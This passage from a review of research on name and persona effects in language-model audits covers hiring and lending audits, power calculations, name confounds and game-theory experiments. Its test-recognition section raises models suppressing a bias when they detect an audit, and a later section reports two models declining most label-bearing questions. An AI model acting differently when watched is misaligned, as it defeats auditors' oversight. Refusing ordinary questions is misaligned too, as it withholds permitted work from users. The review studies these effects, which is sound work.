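This result is in the opposite direction from what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, though it agrees with several recent audits of models. The evidence is fairly weak. With only five names per group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names. Two more hiring results fell just short of significance, with White men's names lowest in one and Black men's lowest in the other. But the pattern also appeared in twelve hiring profiles added later. The researchers found no comparable effect in lending or medical triage.

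As in the résumé audits, the names belonged to the people judged and not to the models.

### A larger audit with almost no effects

An audit's result may also depend on how the task is presented. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess requests for financial help. The models favored ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among several people. Racial gaps averaged $36 when the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, which made the test harder to spot.

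In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi K3. For each field, they paired each of twelve AgentFairBench profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models judged the profiles in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed.

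Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, testing four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's) in each combination of three fields and three formats. To allow for chance findings among so many, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and applies stricter thresholds to smaller ones. If only one comparison stands out, its p-value must be below about 0.0014 to count as significant. None of the 36 was significant after the correction.

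In the lending ratings, applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White-sounding names (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074). Before correction, the p-value is roughly 0.0025, which would look convincing if this were the only test. The hiring ratings had a similar gap of 0.047 points, about half the size Lukk reported. Black-sounding names may therefore have a small advantage in ratings. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points in the other direction, and its confidence interval included zero.

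A result of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell these apart, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity (standard deviations) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
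| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 and above but could not distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero. The disputed effects are of that smaller size.

The other method was an equivalence test. The researchers chose a margin in advance, based on the effects Lukk had published, and tested whether the data ruled out a larger effect. After collecting more hiring rankings, they ruled out a penalty for Black-sounding names of more than 0.052 rank positions, inside their margin of 0.067. They also ruled out an advantage in hiring ratings of more than 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the published size.

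The audit is good evidence that names have no large effect when these models judge applicants in short, standardized prompts. It is weaker evidence against Lukk's reversal, because the ranking format allowed ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own aid requests, both effects were in the published direction, but neither differed significantly from zero. Here too, no model was assigned a name of its own.

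### List position, wording and test recognition

In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data were too noisy to establish that list order mattered more. In an audit that always listed Emily before Lakisha, an effect of list order could look like an effect of ethnicity. The same problem could arise if a purchasing agent were tested under different names and the suppliers it chose from were listed in a different order for each name.

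Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake when they tested two rewordings of their rating instruction. Under one rewording, Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower, but this was because those names happened to be assigned to weaker applications. These applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White-sounding names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference between wordings almost disappeared. Every name therefore has to appear with every task in the reworded prompts as well as in the main experiment.

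Rewording matters at least as much for personas, because a persona is itself text. *Consistent but Biased* reworded all its personas without changing their rules and reran a subset of the cases, and the main effects held. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, instead used a filler control, repeating irrelevant boilerplate to the agent as it worked. The filler caused a small but statistically significant drop in how well the agent kept to its assigned persona. Reminding the agent of the persona had an effect about ten times larger.

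Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. After the models had ranked the candidates, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session with each one, showed it the ranking request it had received, and asked what the request was for. When all four applications were identical except for names that suggested different ethnic groups, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time in their own words, and 100% of the time when they chose from a list of answers. They had also ranked all four of these candidates equally every time.

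The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are a reasonable answer for otherwise identical applications, so the ties do not establish that the models hid a bias because they recognized the test. This kind of test cannot distinguish a fair model from one that suppresses a bias when it detects an audit.

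Whether models appear to recognize a test also depends on how they are asked. When the applications differed in quality as well as in names, the models picked "fairness test" from the list 70% of the time. They picked it 74% of the time for similar rankings with no demographic contrast, so the list was prompting the answer. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias in 2% of the disguised rankings and never for applications shown one at a time.

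That last result is encouraging for an audit of the agent's own name, which also shows the model one name per run. But an unusual instruction such as "Your name is Lakisha" might still attract attention. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses a design that could help test for this. In some runs the prompt describes the task as a replication of a famous psychology experiment, and in others it presents the same task as routine work. Both versions are run with no persona, a highly agreeable persona and a disagreeable one. If a persona changed decisions only when the prompt announced an experiment, the effect would probably not carry over to ordinary work.

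### How many runs and how many names

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts 50% of offers under one name, and an experimenter wants to detect a rise to 55% under another. Two choices determine the number of runs. The usual 5% significance threshold requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. Having an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, known as 80% power, requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80. The variance of a single yes-or-no decision is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.25 near the middle, and comparing two arms doubles it. The number of independent runs needed in each arm is therefore

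$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many runs. With 50 runs per arm, an experiment has 80% power only for shifts of about 28 percentage points or more, so a null result is very weak evidence against smaller effects.

This calculation applies to two particular prompts, and running the agent as Emily 1,570 times still tests only one name. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, likewise warns against treating repeated answers to one prompt as answers from different people.

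Young and Matthews found that differences between groups in how Google's Gemma 3 12B rated patients' pain depended on which White man's name they used as the baseline. On a ten-point scale, patients from the other groups scored an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. A study that used Greg Baker as its only White man could have reported that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's.

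The disadvantage of using too few names is easy to calculate. Suppose again that the acceptance rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To detect a 5-point difference between two groups on one task with 80% power, the experimenter needs roughly the following numbers.

| Names per group | Runs per name | Total runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
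| 16 | 4,900 | 78,400 |
| 20 | 363 | 7,260 |
| 40 | 65 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 19 | 1,900 |

An experiment with twenty names and fifty runs per name would detect a difference of about eight points on a single task. Adding names improves precision far more efficiently than adding runs per name. Fewer names would be enough if those within a group differ less than assumed here, but the experimenter would have to test several to find out.

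Swapping names within a group helps check for this variation. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage by the same two researchers, included a condition that replaced one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent swap is Emily to Kristen. If that changes the acceptance rate as much as changing Emily to Lakisha does, the experimenter has found an effect of individual names but no evidence of an effect of ethnicity.

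### Checks for a persona experiment

A reader can judge an experiment on an agent's name or persona by asking five questions.

- Did the experimenters rerun identical prompts under every name or persona they compared? The baseline has to come from the same model, settings and decision, and any comparison of several groups needs a baseline for the same number of groups.
- Did they use several names per group, and does the reported uncertainty include the differences between those names? For a described persona, the equivalent is several descriptions of the same kind of person.
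- How many comparisons did they make, and did they correct for all of them? A significant result on one task out of twenty is weak evidence unless the experimenters had singled out that task in advance.
- Does the effect keep its direction when they paraphrase the instructions, with the same tasks under every name?
- Could the experiment have found an effect of the size in question? One way to check is to change 5% of the recorded refusals to acceptances under one group of names and see whether the analysis detects it. Adding "you are eager to close deals" to the prompt is a useful further test, because an agent whose decisions do not respond to that line may not be using its persona at all.

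## What a name tells a model, compared with an explicit description

The lines "Your name is Emily" and "You are a woman" both suggest that an agent is female, but the name also suggests several things besides gender, and the explicit label draws more attention to gender. Researchers have compared names with labels mainly for people whom a model advises or judges, so their results apply only in part to an agent's own name.

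### Several signals in one name

A name can suggest a generation, an ethnicity, a social class and a foreign background as well as a gender, and it can be familiar or strange. Most people would picture a purchasing agent called Mildred as older than one called Emily, for example. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) studied common American names, collecting ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A researcher who replaces Emily with Lakisha therefore changes more than the race the name suggests.

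Gaddis (2023) found in *Signaling Class* that people often perceive class and race together, and regards this as a severe problem for experiments that use names to study bias. Names also suggest other traits, which can vary with gender. In *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics*, a study of 2,000 German first names, most of the names people rated highest for intelligence and competence were men's, and all of those rated highest for warmth were women's. If an agent named Emily accepts more offers than one named Greg, the model might be responding to an association with warmth that only some women's names have.

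Adding more names does not solve this problem, because it averages out the quirks of individual names but not a trait that is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose ethnicity has no effect on the purchasing agent, but a name suggesting a wealthy family makes it 10 percentage points more likely to accept the $190 offer. If 60% of the White-sounding names and 30% of the Black-sounding names suggest wealth, the agent will accept 3 percentage points more often under the White-sounding names. Testing a thousand names chosen in the same way would give a more precise estimate of this misleading gap, but would not remove it.

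Researchers can better isolate the effect of race by choosing names that differ in perceived race but have similar ratings for class, age and familiarity. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* provides 44,170 ratings of 600 names, covering perceived race, income, education and citizenship. These ratings record what people associate with a name, and a model's associations may differ, so the experimenter should check those too. Without such checks, an experiment can show that Black-sounding names changed a decision, but it can't establish that race was the cause.

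A company choosing between Emily and Lakisha as a name for its agent only needs to know whether the agent will pay more for chairs under one of them. The cause of any difference matters for predicting the effect of another name, or of a label such as "you are Black".

### Six ways to describe a user

Weeber and colleagues tested whether different cues to the same attribute lead to the same conclusions. All the cues described the user, not the model. They defined ten personas, each by a single gender, ethnic group or age range, and conveyed each persona in six ways. Four used either a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used earlier chats, one written by a real person from the group and the other generated by a model.

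Seven models answered 1,666 questions under each cue. The questions included whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was at fault in a quarrel. The models, none of them recent, were GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The experiment produced about 10.5 million responses, because each persona had several names or wordings and the models answered each prompt three times.

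The correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues' results are weak evidence that the cues are interchangeable, because they mostly show that the same questions get similar answers under every cue. Suppose that average answers vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that personas shift the answers with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the shifts under one cue were unrelated to those under another, the correlation between the two cues' results would still be about 900/909, or 0.99.

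Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between personas in 24 combinations of task and attribute, such as medical advice and gender. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one combination, chats by real people in nine, and attributes stated in the user's message in 20. With the same models and questions, a researcher could therefore find bias in almost every combination or almost none, depending on how the persona was conveyed.

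Which groups the models treated differently also depended on the cue. Real chats made a difference in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. On the quarrels and a political writing task, stating users' ethnicity in the prompt reversed the ordering of Black and White users that often appeared with chat histories.

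These counts call for some caution because each persona had only five names and the significance tests treated every answer as independent, so a quirk of one name or chat could look like a group difference. The difference between one and 20 may also partly reflect placement, since the name was in the system prompt and the stated attribute was in the user's message. Weeber and colleagues suggest that text in the user's message has more influence because it comes later, but they note that Neumann and colleagues (2025) found larger biases with descriptions in the system prompt. Their main recommendation, to test several cues before claiming that a model is biased, applies whichever placement has more influence.

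### Labels, puzzles and names in moral dilemmas

An explicit label might also make a model more careful. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday dilemmas. Each has two options, one of which is better for a particular person in the story. In one dilemma, a teacher must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students, and staying silent would be better for the friend.

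Fourteen models first chose an option without any demographic information. The prompt then introduced four people, and the model had to choose again, assuming that one of them was the person in the story. One version stated each person's gender and ethnicity. In another, the model had to work these out from logic puzzle clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian." In both versions, the gender and ethnicity were those of the person being judged.

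The researchers counted how often adding an identity changed a decision against the person and how often it did so in the person's favor. They excluded Command R7B, which rarely gave a usable answer when the prompt stated identities. Across the other 13 models, replacing the labels with a hard puzzle raised the rate of unfavorable changes by 4.4 percentage points and the rate of favorable changes by only 0.9. Failure to solve the puzzles cannot explain this, because every model identified both attributes correctly in at least 91% of cases. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the models behave fairly when a label makes the prompt resemble a fairness test, and less fairly when the prompt looks less like one.

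There are reasons to doubt this reading. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person in the story is behaving badly, so a decision "against" them, such as reporting a bully, is often right. The shift also affected every group, including men and White people, and left some gaps between groups almost unchanged. The models favored women over men by 2.3 points with labels and 1.8 points with puzzles, relative to their decisions without demographic information. The gap between Hispanic and White people did widen, from 2.9 to 5.0 points.

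The puzzle may also have affected the decisions. In a control experiment on six models, the prompt identified people by names such as Jamal and Emily and included an equally hard puzzle about favorite numbers and letters. For three small models, this reproduced 85% to 100% of the shift, so the effort of solving a puzzle probably explains most of it. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, it reproduced only 19% and 33%. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the rest to the missing label. But the control prompts had no labels either, so this explanation holds only if the models treat names much as they treat labels.

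Another version of the experiment used names without a puzzle. The table gives the net change for eight models, calculated as the rate of changes in the person's favor minus the rate of changes against them, averaged over all groups.

| Model | Names only | Stated labels | Hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | −27.1 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −17.5 | +11.4 | +8.2 |
| GPT-4o | −7.8 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
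| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −5.8 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +4.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.1 | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | +9.4 | +7.4 | +1.5 |

The net change was lower with names than with labels in nine of the fourteen models and higher in five. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time. Some individual changes are very large, which counts against the idea that names are a weak cue. However, the figures average over every group, so they do not measure whether the models treated Jamal worse than Brad. They may reflect the effect of giving people names at all. Gemini's result is also hard to interpret because its net change was −17.5 with names alone but +10.4 with names from the same list plus an irrelevant puzzle.

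The better evidence that labels trigger caution comes from missing answers. Gemma 2 9B gave no usable answer to 99.2% of the questions about whether a person with a stated identity could be the one in the story, compared with 1.5% after a hard puzzle. Command R7B failed to choose an option in 91.3% of the decisions with labels and 0.3% of those with hard puzzles. Most of the other models answered nearly everything in both versions, so this kind of caution is not general.

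### Pay advice for women and men

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models to advise professionals on negotiating a job offer. Their first study used 6,000 open-ended requests in which the candidate stated a gender. The female and male candidates had the same qualifications, were 35 or 45 years old, and worked in one of three occupations. On average, the models recommended a salary $2,408 higher for men.

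The second study replaced the stated gender with first names and matching pronouns. It collected 20,000 responses from each of four models, and all four models recommended higher salaries for men.

| Model | What the name study found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Men's recommended salary $1,594 higher, the smallest gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gaps between the two extremes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Men's recommended salary $15,915 higher, the largest gap |

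These figures don't show that names have a stronger effect than labels, even though most of this range lies above $2,408. The second study used a different, standardized prompt, and the gap depended heavily on the model. The cue also included pronouns, and "she" indicates a candidate's gender almost as plainly as "woman" does. An older experiment, in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024), isolated names better by replacing the pronouns in candidates' biographies with "they" and varying only the first name. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 still recommended salaries that differed by up to 1.8% between women's and men's names in some occupations.

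Names can also suggest class or age, but the rest of the advice suggests that gender most likely explains the gaps Born and colleagues found. In the second study, the models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation assistance for men. These differences closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly each term is associated with a caregiver or a breadwinner (a correlation of −0.71). A difference in perceived class would not obviously produce that pattern. All the names were stereotypically White, so the study cannot show how the advice would differ for a stereotypically Black name such as Lakisha. Both studies tested the effect of the gender of the person receiving the advice, not a gender assigned to the model.

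### Does a weaker cue have a weaker effect?

If a name were only a faint label, its effect would depend on how reliably the model recognized the group. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average decisions under the labels for two groups. Suppose the model reads a name correctly with probability $r$ and otherwise mistakes it for a name from the other group. The gap between the two groups of names would then be

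$$[ra+(1-r)b]-[rb+(1-r)a]=(2r-1)(a-b)$$

In Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teaching applications, the models' accuracy at identifying race and gender was mostly above 90%. At 95% accuracy, the gap from names should be 90% as large as the gap from labels, and in the same direction.

The results from Weeber and colleagues support the view that names have weaker effects than explicit descriptions, but the difference looks too large to be explained by occasional misreading of names. They suggest that models do not link a user's name to the same representation of an attribute that they use when the user states it. A model may be able to say, when asked, that Lakisha is probably Black, yet not use this when giving advice. The results also suggest that models take a stated attribute as a request for personalized advice. A user who mentions being 60 may well want advice suited to that age, but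 signing a message "Mildred" does not imply such a request.

The same prominence can reduce an effect if it makes the model cautious. The missing answers from Gemma and Command R7B are an extreme example. So a label can have a larger or smaller effect than a name, depending on the task. The pay studies do not establish which is more common, because they changed the prompt along with the cue, but they show that a model can give women and men very different advice without an explicit label. A model that passes a fairness test with labels could still treat people differently based on their names.

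### From other people's names to the agent's own

Some of these lessons apply whoever has the name. "Lakisha" suggests class and age as well as gender and ethnicity, whether it belongs to a customer or to the purchasing agent. An experiment on agents therefore needs names matched for class and age, and more than one kind of cue, before anyone can attribute the result to gender or ethnicity.

The size and direction of the effects do not carry over. A salary gap of $15,915 between women and men who ask Claude for advice gives no reason to expect that Claude would negotiate a lower salary when it is named Emily. The explanations for the effects of labels may not carry over either. A model probably takes "You are a woman" in an agent's system prompt as an instruction to play a role. The sentence is not a request for personalized advice, and it does not identify anyone the model could treat unfairly.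 "Your name is Emily" could also be an instruction to play a role, or it could just give the model a name to sign emails with.

There is a little evidence on models that take on an identity themselves. According to Weeber and colleagues, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that a model adopted a group's views on social issues and judgments of toxic language more when given an explicit description than when given a name. This is a reason to expect names to be the weaker cue for agents too, although the finding concerns views and judgments, not decisions about money or risk. Zhang and colleagues tried both stated genders and names in their Werewolf games, but without a baseline for chance variation, which is needed to interpret the changes.

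A developer could compare the cues by giving the purchasing agent the same offers under twenty women's names, twenty men's names, and the labels "You are a woman" and "You are a man". If only the labels changed the agent's acceptance rate, the developer could choose a name with less worry but should leave gender out of the prompt. If only the names changed the rate, the labels might have led the model to avoid treating men and women differently, or the names might have conveyed something other than gender. Repeating the test with names matched for age, class and familiarity would help tell these explanations apart.

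## Strategic choices in games and negotiation

A choice is strategic when its result depends on what someone else does. Whether the purchasing agent should hold out for $180, for example, depends on whether the supplier would lower the price or walk away. Economists study such choices with small games with exact payoffs, and researchers have had language models play them under different names and personas. Much of the evidence comes from two of these games.

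In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low offers, and proposers tend to offer close to half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or exploit the other. The payoffs in a version called Split or Steal are as follows, with the agent's points first.

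| | Partner splits | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent splits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent steals | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, stealing earns more whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner splits, 1 instead of 0 if the partner steals). But if both players steal, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both split. Over many rounds, splitting can earn more, because a partner can punish a theft in the next round.

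Both games are famous, which makes them less suitable for testing models. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* that the classic games may already be in the models' training data, and that answers are sensitive to how the instructions are worded. A name that changes how a model plays the ultimatum game may have no effect on other decisions, such as which office chairs to buy.

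### "Mr." and "Ms." in the ultimatum game

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reports an early experiment with named players, part of a project to simulate human volunteers. The researchers took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 for each of five groups (Native American, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and put "Mr." or "Ms." before each. They then formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder, in which each titled name was the responder ten times.

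The prompt was a third-person story. In one version, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4 out of $10, and the text ends with "Ms. Huang decides to". The researchers computed the probability that the model would continue with "accept" or "reject" instead of sampling a continuation, so their acceptance rates contain no random variation between runs.

Only the largest of the five models accepted high offers and refused low ones roughly as people do. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) identifies it as text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. The average acceptance rate for a $2 offer was 60% when a "Ms." made it to a "Mr." and 20% when a "Mr." made it to a "Ms." Pairs of men and pairs of women behaved alike. Aher and colleagues therefore describe the result as an effect of the pairing, and note that it fits the "chivalry hypothesis", which predicts that men accept worse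 offers from women.

The similarity of the same-title pairs might suggest that the responder's own title makes no difference by itself, but it does. Let $x$ be the acceptance rate, in percent, in same-title pairs. Averaged over both kinds of proposer, the difference between a "Mr." and a "Ms." as responder is

$$\frac{60+x}{2}-\frac{20+x}{2}=20 \text{ percentage points}$$

By the same arithmetic, offers from a "Ms." did 20 points better than offers from a "Mr." In same-title pairs, the two effects cancel. If $x$ is close to 40%, they explain the whole pattern without any special rule for mixed pairs.

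The experiment shows much less about ethnicity. Aher and colleagues report no acceptance rates by surname group in the main text or appendix. They do report that pairs more likely than average to accept one low offer were also more likely to accept another, with correlations above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4. They take this as a sign that the model distinguishes between individual names. But the pairs include the titles, which alone separate some pairs by 40 points, so correlations this high could arise even if the surnames had no consistent effect.

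The experiment used 2,500 name pairs for each combination of titles, so a few unusual surnames do not explain the gap between 60% and 20%. However, the result comes from one old model and one prompt template. "Mr." and "Ms." specify gender, so they are closer to explicit labels than to name cues. The prompt also asks the model to continue a story about Ms. Huang, and a model told "You are Ms. Huang" might decide differently. The researchers wrote new versions of their three other experiments in case the models had memorized the originals, but they used the ultimatum game in its standard form.

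### Later models in the same game

A search found no direct rerun of these name pairs on a later model. Aher and colleagues used GPT-4 only in a different experiment. The closest match is an experiment in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), in which Gemma-7B, a small Google model, played the ultimatum game as "Joseph" (he/him) or "Kelly" (she/her). The experiment varied the sum from 2 to 10 units and ran each configuration 100 times.

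The names made almost no difference. Average offers were between 46% and 48% of the sum in every pairing. The lowest offer the model would usually accept averaged 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. Male responders were therefore slightly harder to satisfy, the opposite of what Aher and colleagues found. With only one name per gender, such a small gap could easily come from the particular names rather than from gender. The paper's conclusion calls the gender effects "modest but significant", but its main text reports no significance test for them.

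Gemma-7B also accepted nearly every positive offer, which left little room for a name to change its acceptance rate. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted almost any offer above 20 coins out of 100 when they had no persona.

To make agents decide more like people, Kitadai and colleagues built 1,000 personas from a survey of individuals in the United States, using either six or 21 measured traits, such as altruism, patience and dislike of having less than others. They compared the agents' choices with those of human players. The table shows the typical offer and the distance between the responders' choices and the human data, where zero is a perfect match.

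| Model | Typical offer without a persona | Offers with personas | Responders' distance from human data (no persona / 6 traits / 21 traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 40 | Shifted towards 50 | 0.289 / 0.137 / 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | Spread out below 50 | 0.332 / 0.213 / 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40, almost without exception | Concentrated at 50 | 0.227 / 0.082 / 0.172 |

When given personas, all three models refused unfair offers more often as responders. As proposers, GPT-4o and Gemini became more generous with the same set of personas, while Claude made more offers below an even split.

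Varied prompts, rather than the traits themselves, may explain part of the change. All 1,000 agents without a persona received the same instructions at a temperature of zero, so there was almost nothing to make the proposers' offers differ. Each agent with a persona had a different prompt, and any varied text might have spread out the offers. A control group with irrelevant personal details would have tested this. The survey data also included age, gender and country of residence, but the experiment never varied these separately, so it cannot show whether a woman's persona bargains differently from a man's.

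Wording alone can change the results of this game. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) ran an ultimatum game in several languages and repeated it with reworded prompts. Acceptance rates in English stayed between 91.9% and 93.3%. In Punjabi, however, the first player's win rate was 70.8% under one rewording and between 52.2% and 56.7% under the others. A difference between two names that was measured with only one wording could therefore be real for that prompt but disappear with another.

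### Gender labels and first names in Werewolf

The Werewolf experiment by Zhang and colleagues had two parts, and only the second used first names. The first part consisted of 96 games with explicit gender labels, also played by GLM-3. Each game had two Werewolves; a Seer, who learns one player's role each night; a Guard, who protects one player; and three Villagers, who have no special power. The researchers balanced the labels so that each role was male and female equally often.

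A study of agents playing Werewolf compared each choice an agent made when the prompt stated its gender with the choice it made when the prompt did not. Votes changed in more than half of cases for every role, as did the night-time choices of the Werewolves and the Guard. Only the Seer's night-time choice usually stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an agent with no stated gender behaved more like the same agent labeled male or labeled female.

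| Decision | Werewolf | Guard | Seer | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time choice | Male | Neither | Female | – |
| Vote | Neither | Male | Female | Female |
| Trust in other players | Male | Male | Male | Male |

The first two rows contain two results for male, three for female and two for neither, which is about what chance would produce. The third row is uniform but hard to interpret because the paper's formula, as printed, counts an agent as "closer to male" when its trust scores match those of the male version less well. The results in that row may therefore be reversed.

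In the second part, which used first names instead of labels, more than half of the votes changed again. The Guard's night-time choices changed most and the Seer's least, as they had with labels. Zhang and colleagues see this similarity as confirmation that the names affect the choices by conveying gender.

A simpler explanation is that some decisions vary more than others even when nothing in the prompt changes. The Guard often has to choose whom to protect with no useful information, so its choice may differ between any two runs. If so, the Guard would be the most changeable role and the Seer the steadiest whether the experimenters added labels, names or nothing. Without reruns of identical prompts, this explanation cannot be ruled out.

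The agents' written reasoning is better evidence that they sometimes considered gender when making decisions. One Guard noted that it had no information about the Werewolves, then chose to protect player 4, "who is the only male player other than me". A Werewolf mentioned that a player was female when explaining why she was a potential target. These are selected examples, and they concern the gender of other players as well as the agent's own. They suggest that an agent may use gender to choose when it has no better reason. If so, the effect would be largest where the decision matters least to the agent's success.

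The researchers also measured persuasion by recording how much the sheriff, the player who leads the discussion, changed the other players' trust and votes. Overall, sheriffs with men's and women's names were about equally persuasive. Differences did appear within individual roles, especially Werewolves, and for individual names. For example, Kenneth changed the others' trust most when playing the Guard.

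Zhang and colleagues also point to low win rates for Kenneth as Guard and for Keith and Judith as Seer. These rates come from very few games. Each game has one Guard, so with seven names and 70 games, each name was the Guard about ten times. If the Guard's and Seer's side wins half of its games whatever the names, a given name has a 5.5% chance of winning two or fewer out of ten. With seven names in two roles, the chance that at least one of the 14 win rates is this low is about 55%.

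Another problem is that the names come from different generations, because the researchers took the most popular names that are almost exclusively male or female in US records going back to the nineteenth century. Mildred was popular early in the twentieth century, and Scott several decades later. With four men's names and three women's, one old-fashioned name can shift a group's average considerably. GLM-3 may well have responded to these names, but the experiment does not show that it responded to gender.

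### Personas in the prisoner's dilemma

A backstory gives an agent much more to act on than a first name does. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* describes an experiment with 20 personas, each with a Portuguese name, an age and a short biography. Beatriz Ferreira, a 21-year-old psychology student, believes the best of people and forgives easily. Pedro Silva, a 28-year-old car salesman, is friendly but always thinking of his own gain. Four models with downloadable weights played these characters: Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which was told how to talk but not how to play.

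In each game's 15 rounds, the two players exchanged a few sentences in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal. Both split in about 74% of the 2,400 total rounds, one player stole while the other split in fewer than 11%, and both stole in the rest.

The researchers sorted the personas into five groups by personality. Trusting, dutiful and emotionally vulnerable characters split the money most often. Self-interested and analytical ones exploited their partners most, and the analytical group had the lowest share of rounds in which both players split the money. That group has only two members, a detached woman who analyzes everything and a man who loves risk.

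The choice of model also made a large difference. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, which left little variation in which a persona effect could appear. The two Gemma models used more varied strategies, including retaliation after a theft. Ministral often announced its decision during the conversation, which may have influenced its partner's choice.

The experiment had 160 sessions, one for each combination of persona, model and temperature. Without repeated sessions, there is no way to tell how much of the difference between two personas is due to chance. The 15 rounds within a session can't substitute for repeated sessions, because one early theft can determine what happens in all the later rounds.

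The experiment also cannot separate the effect of names from that of biographies. All five self-interested characters are men, and all three dutiful ones are women. If the men stole more often, that may be because the researchers had described most of them as selfish or suspicious. To test for an effect of gender, the researchers would have to give the car salesman's biography to a character named Pedro in some sessions and Ana in others.

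A shorter persona makes the effect of the instruction easier to isolate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), agents built on five commercial models each receive a one-line persona, such as "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent learns the other's persona, so each can react only to the other's moves. This avoids the ambiguity in Werewolf, where every agent could see the other players' names. However, the software records a theft after three unusable replies. If the word "selfish" makes a model more likely to give unusable replies, the persona would seem to cause more stealing than it does.

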